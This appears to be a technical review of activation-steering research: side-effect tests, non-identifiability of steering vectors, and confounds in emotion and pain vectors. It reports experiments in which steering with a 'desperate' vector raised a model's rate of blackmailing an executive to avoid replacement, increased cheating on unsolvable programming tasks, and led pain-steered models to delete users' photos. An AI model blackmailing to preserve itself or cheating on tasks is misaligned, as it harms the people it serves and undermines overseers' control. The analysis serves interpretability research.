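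A steering test can fail because of a poor choice of layer or strength rather than a bad vector. With one fixed layer and strength, the pass rates in five Qwen3 models were 50%, 88%, 25%, 50% and 25%. When the researchers chose the layer and strength on some concepts and tested on others, the rates rose to between 71% and 100%. They also expressed the strength as a fraction of the activation's length, to make it comparable across models.

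This test is easier to pass than Xu and Sun's because the difference only has to be detectable, not large enough to be useful. The subtraction also cancels anything the two concepts have in common, so a vector that mainly promoted cities, and Paris slightly more than Tokyo, could pass. A vector that only made certain words more likely could also pass, since the scored words for Paris include "Paris", "France" and "Eiffel", and some of the sentences used to build the vector contain the concept's name. Wu, Zhao and Chen acknowledge that they did not test vectors built without the names.

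Another control is to reverse the vector. If adding v increases a concept, subtracting v should decrease that concept by more than it changes neighbouring ones. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) includes this test on mathematical concepts. The researchers steered with the vector for a general concept while the model wrote about a more specific one. They then had the unsteered model reread each text and measured 136 concepts in its activations.

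Adding the vector moved the general concept more than its relatives on average, but the general concept's median rank among the 136 was only 17th to 48th. Subtracting the vector at high strength raised the measurements for every concept, including the one it should have lowered, and those for closely related concepts rose by 25 to 143 standard deviations. Changes this large suggest that steering pushed the text far outside its normal range, so subtraction is a fairer test at moderate strength. When the vectors were added at a lower strength, on prompts with no mathematical concept, 48 of 53 moved their own concept in the intended direction in the larger model, and 36 in the smaller one.

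### How large a side effect is too large

Testing only one rival concept can miss side effects on other behaviours. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* tests for these more broadly by steering three models with vectors for up to 52 behaviours and having a judge score every response on 67 behaviours. It reports statistically significant side effects in 33–50% of the behaviour pairs tested, or about 22 to 33 per vector. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering toward clear explanations of policy raised the score for initiative by more than one point out of four.

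To limit side effects, the researchers also required that, in a trial run, a vector's effect on the behaviour it targeted be at least 1.5 times its largest effect on any other. If steering toward empathy raised the empathy score by 0.6, for example, no other score could change by more than 0.4. They used this rule to choose sets of test prompts, not to approve individual vectors. To enter the main study, a vector only had to move its target score significantly in the right direction.

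A user could apply the same ratio to a finished vector, but some behaviours are easier to move than others. The behaviour the judge scored explained 34–49% of the variation in effect size, while the steering vector explained only 5–15%. A vector for a behaviour that is hard to move could fail the rule because another behaviour, such as initiative, responds to almost any steering. The competing-target test avoids this problem by comparing the same behaviour's score under two vectors.

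Steering can have side effects on other behaviours even when the steering vector has low cosine similarity with their vectors. Cosine similarity explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects, and it can't show when one behaviour's effect on another differs from the reverse effect. Of the pairs in which each behaviour significantly affected the other, 18–26% had effects of opposite sign. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

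Testing every vector on dozens of behaviours takes a lot of work, so it helps to predict which behaviours a vector is most likely to affect. The researchers used unsteered text to estimate how a vector's effect changes through several layers, then applied a probe for each behaviour to the result. This method got the direction right for 68–78% of the largest side effects it predicted. The size of a side effect was easier to predict from how readily the behaviour had responded to other vectors, but this requires earlier steering experiments.

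*SteeringControl* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) provides a fixed set of tests for vectors that target bias, harmful output or hallucination. It measures changes in ten other areas, including sycophancy, reasoning and political views. The side effects depended on the combination of method, model and target. A broad set like this can find unexpected effects, but testing a closely related concept is a better way to check whether a vector moves the concept it is named after. For pain vectors, which the next section covers, sadness and fear are natural choices.

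### Why steering results cannot identify a unique vector

Even if a user matches the data perfectly and the vector passes all these tests, other vectors might pass them too. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that many vectors can have the same effect on the output, so behaviour alone can't show which direction represents a concept.

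For weak steering, the change in the model's output scores is approximately proportional to the vector:

output(h + αv) ≈ output(h) + αJv

J is the Jacobian, a table of how strongly each output score responds to each entry of the activation. If some direction v₀ has no effect on the output, then Jv₀ = 0 and

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

If adding v₀ to an activation never changes the output, the vectors v and v + v₀ steer identically. For example, if an activation had two entries and the output depended only on the first, (2, 0) and (2, 5) would have the same effect.

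Venkatesh and Kurapath assume that the layers respond smoothly to small changes, that the prompts are varied enough to reveal the concept, and that at least some directions affect the output. The proof also requires a direction with no effect, which these assumptions do not guarantee. A model has far more output scores than activation entries, so every direction could have some effect. They rely on evidence that many directions have very little effect. The proof also does not account for J changing from prompt to prompt, so a direction that has no effect on one prompt might affect another.

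They tested the idea on formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness in a Llama and a Qwen model. They added a random direction at right angles to each vector, then compared how strongly the responses showed the trait with and without the addition. They measured this with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and counted anything below 0.2 as negligible. The average d was 0.119 in Llama and 0.131 in Qwen.

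This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a random direction in thousands of dimensions should have little to do with formality and so should hardly change a formality score. The random direction still changed the model's output. For formality in Qwen, it moved the next-token scores by a distance of 40.9, nearly as much as the steering vector did (43.7). For truthfulness, it moved them slightly more than the steering vector did (118 against 113).

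Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared difference-of-means vectors with principal components. The cosine similarities ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet Cohen's d stayed below 0.27. In Llama, the two sentiment vectors pointed in partly opposite directions but led to similar scores. They may share the part that affects the model's output, but the scores would also be similar if neither vector had much effect on sentiment.

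In another test, they kept the same vectors and changed the topic or genre of the prompts. They conclude that the original vector and its altered version remained equivalent, but on the original kinds of prompt, d was about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, far above their limit for equivalence. They attribute this to noisy classifiers. The test also doesn't address topic confounds, because any topic content would be the same in both vectors. Finding one would require scoring how much each vector moves the output toward the topic.

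The non-identifiability argument limits what a user can infer from successful steering, because the vector may contain parts that don't affect the output. Those parts are harmless for steering but could mislead someone who uses the vector as a probe. If a topic does affect the output, a test that scores the topic can find it. The argument doesn't mean that clean data give the wrong vector, since the difference of means is uniquely defined for any contrast set.

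### Concepts that separate in a probe but not in steering

Steering toward one concept may also move another, even when a probe can tell the two apart. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied this in *From Isolation to Entanglement* with about 382,000 generated sentences, each labelled for voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and domain (such as news or science). They could control how often positive sentiment occurred together with science.

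They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Most features predicted only one of the four concepts, and ordinary linear probes also distinguished the concepts well. By these measures, the models represented the concepts separately.

Mueller and colleagues then steered with the feature most correlated with each concept value, such as past tense, and used probes at the last layer to measure the change in all the other values. Their selectivity score divides the change in the target value by the sum of the changes in the values of the other three concepts. The table shows the average score for three kinds of autoencoder.

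| Autoencoder | Pythia, correlation 0.1 | Pythia, correlation 0.9 | Gemma, correlation 0.1 | Gemma, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| SSAE | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

Because the denominator adds up seven to nine changes, a score of 0.29 corresponds to an average side effect about 40–50% as large as the change in the target, which is substantial. Some features did much better than the average.

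Mueller and colleagues found that each feature affected several concepts by itself. Raising the correlation between sentiment and science in the training data from 0.1 to 0.9 did not consistently make steering less selective, so most of the side effects did not come from that correlation. The features did not interfere with each other either, since steering with two at once produced almost exactly the sum of their separate effects.

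The experiment used autoencoder features, so the figures may not apply to difference-of-means vectors. The steering was also strong, at five times the feature's highest value in the training data. But the results give a clear reason not to infer from a good probe score that steering will be selective.

### A correlation in the data or an overlap in the model

Side effects can come from the contrast data, from the model, or from both. Under the additive model, a vector for a concept with step C and a neighbour with step T is

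v = C + δT

where δ is the difference between the neighbour's shares in the positive and negative texts. Let a be the effect of C on the neighbour's score and b the effect of T on the same score. If the effects simply add up, steering at α = 1 changes the neighbour's score by

a + δb

In the side effect a + δb, δb comes from the skewed data and a comes from the model. If a = 0.2 and b = 1, a skew of δ = 0.7 gives a side effect of 0.9, and balancing the data reduces it to 0.2. To separate the two parts, the user can build vectors with several known values of δ and measure the side effect of each. Any side effect that remains at δ = 0 comes from the model or from another, unbalanced confound.

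A user could also overcorrect. In this example, a skew of −0.2, meaning the neighbour is more common in the negative texts, would cancel the side effect. But subtracting 0.2T may also weaken the concept, as projection does when two directions overlap.

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* found widespread side effects, and about 64% of the variation in them lay along one dimension, from long, elaborate responses with examples and next steps to short, minimal ones. The contrast prompts may have put elaboration into many of the vectors, because they asked the model to express or suppress each behaviour, and expressing many of them, such as giving examples or showing initiative, means writing more. Alternatively, the model might link these behaviours internally. The study did not vary the prompts in a way that would separate the two explanations.

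Two concepts may overlap in a model because their directions in the activations are similar, or because later layers turn quite different directions into similar behaviour. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports an example of the second kind. Its vectors for five traits, including autonomy, persistence and tool use, had cosine similarities of at most 0.086, but steering with them changed the model's behaviour along one common axis of agency. Projecting one of these vectors out of another would change almost nothing, since they are already nearly at right angles.

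Related directions don't always cause large side effects. In *PERSONA* (2026), steering toward "nervous" also made the model more "careless", a correlated trait, but the increase was only 18% as large as the increase in "nervous". Separating overlapping directions can also weaken steering. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found correlations between the vectors for personality traits such as agreeableness and openness. Forcing all the vectors to be at right angles reduced the correlations but made steering much less effective, which suggests that the shared part contributed to the steering effect.

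## Emotion and pain vectors: the controls applied and what remained

Emotion and pain are hard to isolate as concepts because texts about them also contain related emotions, bodily reactions and typical vocabulary. Two research groups have combined several of the controls described above to isolate them, though neither claims to have shown that a model feels anything. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, built vectors for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, built pain vectors in 25 models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

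### The same 100 topics for every emotion

Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude write the stories. Each prompt gave an emotion for the main character and a topic, such as finding a grandmother's engagement ring in a pawn shop. They collected 12 stories for each pairing of an emotion with one of 100 topics, 205,200 in total. They banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so Claude had to convey the emotion through actions, body language, dialogue, thoughts and setting.

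For each story, they averaged the activations from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then averaged the results over each emotion's 1,200 stories and subtracted the mean over all the emotions.

Properties unrelated to emotion still affected some of the scores, so Sofroniew and colleagues projected out the main components of emotionally neutral text, enough to explain half of its variance. This text consisted of dialogues in which a person asks an AI assistant for facts, code or practical help.

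Using the same topics for every emotion does not fully balance the subject matter, because Claude chose events to suit the emotion. In one "desperate" story about the pawn shop, the character's rent cheque has bounced, his phone is cut off and he has come to pawn his games console. If money trouble is more common in desperate stories than in others, it enters the vector. The five tokens that the "desperate" vector directly promotes most include "bankrupt", which could reflect this confound or an ordinary association between bankruptcy and desperation. The neutral dialogues probably couldn't remove money trouble, because their prompt excluded emotionally charged topics.

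Vectors for related emotions, such as "afraid", "scared" and "terrified", can still share a component after centring, as other centred vectors can. The first principal component of the 171 vectors accounts for 26% of their variance and mostly separates pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones. A vector for one unpleasant emotion is therefore likely to include a component for unpleasantness in general.

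### Checks on the emotion vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues reexamined the stories and found that the vectors generally responded most strongly where the text expressed or implied the emotion. A confound such as narrative style would probably have produced a more even response across the text. They concluded that the vectors mainly represent emotion concepts, but that some dataset confounds probably remain.

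Repeating the analyses with the raw vectors, before the projection, gave the same qualitative findings. The projection mostly reduced token-to-token fluctuations. Both sets of vectors could still contain confounds that were absent from the neutral dialogues.

In 12 new requests that implied an emotion without naming it, such as one from a user whose dog had just died, the matching vectors responded strongly. Vectors built from dialogues instead of stories gave similar scores on these requests, with an average squared correlation of 0.66 across emotions.

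Sofroniew and colleagues' best-controlled prompts differed only in a number. In one example, a user feels great after taking either 1,000 mg or a life-threatening 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for help getting more. In the early layers, the score for "terrified" showed no clear systematic difference between the doses. In the later layers, it was higher for the dangerous dose, especially at the last token before the reply, even though the user's words were cheerful in both versions.

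The surrounding wording is identical, so it can't be the cause. But the test doesn't distinguish terror from danger or a medical emergency, which also increase with the dose. Prompts in which a character is unaware of a danger, or is terrified of something harmless, would help separate them.

Negation gave a similar pattern across layers. In the early layers, an emotion vector responded to its emotion word whether the user reported feeling the emotion or not. By the late layers, its score when the user denied the emotion had fallen to nearly zero. So the same vector can be confounded with the presence of a word at one layer and much less so at another.

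Sofroniew and colleagues also trained a probe on five kinds of dialogue to detect a character's emotion even when the character was hiding it or talking about something else. On a held-out tenth of the data, the probe chose the right one of 15 emotions 39–83% of the time, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with 7% for guessing. But the natural documents with the highest scores had little discernible emotional content, and the researchers suspected that the probe had learned quirks of its training data.

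They also steered an earlier version of the model in a test where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. Without steering, the model chose blackmail in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector, at 5% of the typical length of an activation, raised this to 72%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to zero. Adding the "calm" vector lowered the rate to zero, and subtracting it raised the rate to 66%. The "happy" and "sad" vectors both reduced blackmail, so a general shift toward unpleasantness does not explain the result.

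Steering with the "desperate" vector also increased cheating on programming tasks that the model could complete only by cheating. In one example, the text showed no sign of desperation, which suggests that the vector does more than insert desperate-sounding words. It could still contain urgency or pressure to succeed, either of which might encourage cheating. Researchers could test this by building vectors for urgency without desperation and comparing their effects with those of the "desperate" vector.

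### The emotion vectors in open models

In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) repeated the procedure in Gemma 2 27B, a model without assistant training. Claude Sonnet 4.5 again wrote 205,200 stories. Hollowell read 300 of them and found that none used the word for its intended emotion and that 298 clearly showed that emotion.

The neutral-text projection removed 18% of the variance in Gemma's raw vectors. Hollowell kept the raw vectors for comparison but used the cleaned ones as the standard. The first principal component of the cleaned vectors correlated at 0.72 with human ratings of valence (how pleasant an emotion is), compared with 0.81 in Claude. The second correlated at 0.67 with ratings of arousal (how intense it is), compared with 0.66 in Claude. But the arousal result held only in late layers and with all 171 emotions,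 so Hollowell did not count it as replicated.

Some of this structure was already present in the token embeddings, the fixed vectors that enter the first layer before the model processes any context. Their correlation was 0.48 with valence but only 0.18 with arousal. Sofroniew and colleagues had expected simple word representations to show similar structure. A resemblance to human ratings is therefore weak evidence that a vector represents more than the usual associations of words.

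On natural text, at least 52% of the cleaned vectors scored highest on a token that expresses no concept by itself. Even when the document contained the vector's emotion word, that word scored highest only 6.1% of the time. This makes a list of top-scoring tokens a poor guide to what a vector represents. It doesn't necessarily mean that the vectors are confounded, because models can summarise the sentiment of a passage at a punctuation mark.

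In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) tested whether the vectors depend on which model writes the stories. Two smaller models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, each wrote nine stories per emotion, and each model then read both sets. The researchers tested only cleaned vectors, and their highest correlation with valence at any layer ranged from 0.72 to 0.83 across the four combinations of reader and writer.

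For arousal, the highest correlations were 0.45 in Apertus and 0.41 in Gemma when Gemma wrote the stories, but only 0.17 and 0.21 when Apertus wrote them. Both models did better with Gemma's stories, so the difference probably comes from the text. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity and physical signs of arousal. The cleaning did not make the vectors independent of which model wrote the stories, and 1,200 stories per emotion from a single writer would have the same limitation.

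### Five kinds of pain and five controls

Tagliabue and colleagues defined pain broadly. Their 100 pain sentences cover physical injury, grief, humiliation, being forced to act against one's values, and repeated failure or confusion. The 100 control sentences cover fear, negative emotions such as anger and disgust, bad events in the world, painless bodily sensations, and neutral facts. Each category has 20 sentences. Every sentence ends with "I feel:", where the researchers usually recorded the activation.

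The dataset has two versions. The templated version changes only one or two key words between categories and matches verbs and length. Most of the experiments used the other version, which has freer, more natural wording.

The pain vector is the average over the pain sentences minus the average over all the controls. Painless bodily sensations make up a fifth of the controls, and physical pain makes up a fifth of the pain sentences, so bodily sensation should roughly cancel. Unpleasantness does not fully cancel, because all of the pain sentences are unpleasant but only three of the five control categories are. If unpleasantness adds the same shift to every unpleasant sentence, as the additive model assumes, two-fifths of that shift would remain.

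The researchers then projected out the components that explained half of the variance among the controls. Since some controls are unpleasant and others are not, this probably removed much of the remaining unpleasantness. It may also have removed part of the pain step, since projection removes any overlap with those components.

Across the 25 models, the held-out AUROC ranged from 0.91 to 1.00 (median 0.98) for the free wording and from 0.85 to 0.94 for the templated wording. The test sentences were new but came from the same ten categories. A stricter test would build the vector from four kinds of pain and check whether it separates the fifth, such as grief, from the controls.

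The cosine similarity between the pain vector and the vectors for neighbouring concepts depended on what the researchers subtracted. They first built the fear and negative-emotion vectors by subtracting only the neutral sentences, but built the pain vector by subtracting all five control categories. They then rebuilt all the vectors with the same baseline. The table gives average similarities for the free wording.

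| Sentences subtracted | Pain and fear | Pain and negative emotion |
|---|---|---|
| All controls for pain, neutral for the others | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Neutral for every vector | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| All controls for every vector | 0.08 | 0.14 |

Tagliabue and colleagues acknowledge that the low similarities partly result from how the pain vector was built, because subtracting fear and negative-emotion sentences pushes it away from those concepts. This may suit a user who wants a vector for pain apart from general distress, but the 0.12 doesn't show that the model represents pain and fear as unrelated. Sadness was not one of the five controls, and its vector kept a higher similarity of 0.38 with the pain vector.

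### Injury without pain

The vector might respond to injury instead of pain. To test this, Tagliabue and colleagues wrote sentences about injuries in which the person explicitly feels no pain. In every model, these sentences scored below the pain sentences but above the controls without an injury.

The pain sentences averaged about 0.7 to 0.9, and the original controls were about as far below zero. Sentences about painless injuries scored between −0.4 and 0.3, which is 25% to 69% of the way from the controls to the pain sentences, taking −0.8 and 0.8 as the averages for those two groups. Averaging over all the tokens, instead of using the last one, moved the painless injuries closer to the controls.

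Injury seems to be more than a minor confound at the last token in the models at the upper end of the range, although Tagliabue and colleagues call it minor. They also suggest that the model may not have fully processed the negation by that token, in which case some of the score could come from the mention of pain. Sentences that deny pain without describing an injury would help separate the two explanations.

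Across 420 short conversations, the pain vector scored an average of 0.43 when a user insulted, rejected or threatened the model, −0.60 when a user described their own suffering, and −0.35 in neutral conversations. Conversations about a user's physical pain had the lowest average of all 21 categories, at −1.43, so the vector is not a general detector of pain in a conversation.

The first two groups differ in content as well as in who suffers, so the researchers rewrote 60 of the hostile conversations to have the user aim the same words at themselves. For example, "You're an idiot" became "I'm an idiot". The pain score fell by 0.39 to 0.51, depending on the category, which was about half of its rise above the neutral conversations. Fear and negative emotion fell by only 0.10 to 0.22. The target of the hostility clearly matters, but about half of the rise in the pain score remained after the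 target changed.

Even the part of the vector's response that depends on the target might not be specific to the model. When the researchers swapped the roles so that the assistant insulted the user, the vector responded about as strongly just before the user's reply. The vector may therefore track harm to whoever speaks next.

### Steering with pain, fear, sadness and random vectors

Tagliabue and colleagues steered all 25 models with the free-wording vector while the models continued neutral sentences ending in "I feel:". As the steering strength increased, the text moved from vague discomfort to descriptions of worthlessness and failure, and eventually to repetition or nonsense. It almost never mentioned the body. The vector from the templated sentences had similar effects in 23 models, although the words it directly promotes include "burning" and "excruciating".

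So the output is more than a list of the words that the vector promotes. But its content may partly reflect the dataset, because four of the five kinds of pain are not physical. Building a separate vector for each kind would show whether the model expresses all of them as worthlessness.

The researchers first finetuned Qwen2.5-32B to stop it from answering that an AI has no feelings. They then compared the pain vector with others of the same length by giving the model a choice between two buttons, each with a description of its effect. The table gives the percentage of first choices that went to the first option in each row.

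| Choice | No steering | Random | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos, or do nothing | 0 | 13 | 3 | 59 | 75 |
| Delete the user's photos, or turn on a lamp | 0 | 8 | 7 | 10 | 83 |
| Delete the user's photos, or delete their spam | 0 | 19 | 16 | 61 | 94 |
| Delete its own weights, or turn on a lamp | 1 | 15 | 15 | 36 | 88 |
| Agree with a false claim, or correct it | 0 | 11 | 15 | 13 | 3 |

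The sadness vector shows why a random baseline isn't enough. When the alternative was to do nothing, it had most of the pain vector's effect, and in a 72-billion-parameter model its effect was slightly larger (54% compared with 51%). The two differed most when the alternative was a harmless action such as turning on a lamp. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the fear vector had an effect close to that of the random vectors.

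A comparison with 100 more random directions supports the result for some choices but not others. On each of four choices that didn't promise relief, at most five random directions matched the pain vector. On five other buttons, which promised to relieve the model's pain but caused some harm, 22 of the 100 random directions did as well as the pain vector or better overall.

The promise of relief did not explain the harmful choices. The steered model chose to delete the photos 75% of the time when that was the button's only stated effect, but 55% of the time when the button was also said to relieve the model's pain. When one button offered relief with no downside and the other did nothing, steering with the pain vector lowered how often the model chose relief from 86% to 56%.

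When the researchers asked which button was better and which was worse, the steered model named the harmful one both times on 52% of the prompts, so it did not consistently prefer harm. The vector may instead make the model choose whichever option describes damage. Steering did not cause a general failure to answer questions, since the model still got 99.6% of simple two-option questions right.

These results show that the pain, sadness and fear vectors have different effects, but not that pain explains the difference. Deleting photos is not a measure of pain, and the experiment did not score pain and sadness separately, which Xu and Sun's competing-target test would require. The differences also depend on the steering strength. At half the strength, most choices stayed close to those of the unsteered model. At one and a half times the strength, the rate of choosing to delete the photos instead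 of doing nothing fell from 95% to 40% when the delete button came first, but rose to 71% when it came second.

### Replacing the model with averaged word vectors

A high AUROC on emotions or pain could come from vocabulary alone. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested this with static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words that tend to occur near it. For example, "sharp" has the same vector in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit". Barenholtz averaged each text's word vectors, which ignores word order, then computed differences of means and projected out unwanted components as in the original studies.

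For pain, Barenholtz used the sentences from an earlier version of *The Pain Axis*. With word embeddings, the held-out AUROC was 0.85 to 0.88 for the free wording and 0.77 to 0.80 for the templated wording, depending on the embeddings. An independent review had reached only 0.73 and 0.67 with surface features such as keywords. It concluded that the separation was not lexical, but the keywords had missed much of the information in the vocabulary.

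Sofroniew and colleagues had not released their stories, so for emotions Barenholtz used a smaller set that Qwen2.5-7B wrote from the same prompt. It contained 709 usable stories about 12 emotions. On held-out topics, the average AUROC for separating one emotion from the other 11 was 0.84 to 0.88. The averaged word vectors identified the right emotion 41–51% of the time, versus 8% by chance. Barenholtz did not run a language model on these stories, so we can't tell how much better one would have done.

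Barenholtz also built emotion vectors without stories, by taking the word vector for each emotion's name and subtracting the average of the other 11. These had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.80, so the usual associations of a word like "angry" were enough to recognise many stories in which the word never appeared.

The word ban removes an emotion's name but not the other words that tend to accompany it, and it may encourage stock descriptions of body language. Two of the five sample "nervous" stories that Sofroniew and colleagues published have a character wiping their palms on their jeans, and in two of the five "surprised" stories, someone's jaw goes slack. A probe trained on such stories could learn to detect these phrases rather than the character's emotion.

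New topics don't remove these associations, because the vocabulary accompanies the emotion in every topic, much as sentence length accompanied formality in the earlier example. A slack jaw, for instance, can appear in a text about a recipe box or a vegetable garden. Barenholtz found the same in Reddit comments labeled with 27 emotions. Removing every comment that contained an emotion word or a synonym lowered the AUROC only from 0.79–0.82 to 0.78–0.81.

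This vocabulary is useful for finding emotional passages, but it is a confound if a high score is supposed to show that the model has inferred an unstated emotion from the situation.

### Where the language models did better

Barenholtz describes the word vectors as a lower bound on what word associations can achieve, and the language models exceeded that bound on several tests. The last two rows of the table come from Tagliabue and colleagues' own comparison with word embeddings, which they added in the third version of their paper.

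| Pain test | Averaged word vectors | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out AUROC, free wording | 0.85 to 0.88 | 0.91 to 1.00 |
| Held-out AUROC, templated wording | 0.77 to 0.80 | 0.85 to 0.94 |
| Similarity with fear, neutral sentences subtracted | 0.54 to 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Similarity with sadness | 0.10 to 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Similarity between free-wording and templated vectors | 0.14 to 0.30 | 0.61 |
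| Score for harm to the model minus score for the user's suffering | −0.44 to 0.30 | 1.03 |

The word vectors also separated pain from intense positive experiences poorly (AUROC 0.66 to 0.71), while the language models separated them in every case. But the word vectors did at least as well on injuries without pain, which scored −0.07 to −0.67, compared with −0.4 to 0.3 for the language models. An average of word vectors can't apply a "no" to the right word, so passing this test doesn't require understanding negation. The word vectors' low scores presumably come from words about numbness.

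Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that statistical correlations between words can't account for all the properties of their vector. Their argument is convincing if those correlations are simple averages of word vectors. "You're an idiot" and "I'm an idiot" have almost the same average, so only a method that uses context could respond very differently to them. But a language model could also learn associations between whole phrases and their contexts. The comparison shows that the models use context, but it doesn't show that the vector represents pain.

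The baseline can't explain the results for prompts that differ only in a number, for a similar reason. In an average of word vectors, changing 1,000 to 8,000 has the same effect whether the sentence is about milligrams of Tylenol or steps walked. The model's score for "terrified" rose when the number made the dose dangerous, which requires combining the number with the rest of the sentence.

Barenholtz also excludes steering from the comparison. Static embeddings have no later layers that could turn an added vector into text or choices, so steering can't be tested on them. Successful steering shows that a direction affects the model, which a high AUROC cannot show. But a direction made of word associations could also affect the model, for example by making it continue as if the text had already mentioned money trouble or failure.

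One test could start by scoring new texts by their averaged word vectors, then build a steering vector from pairs with matching scores that differ in the emotion a reader would infer. If this steering vector still had the same effects, the word associations captured by the score would be unlikely to explain them.
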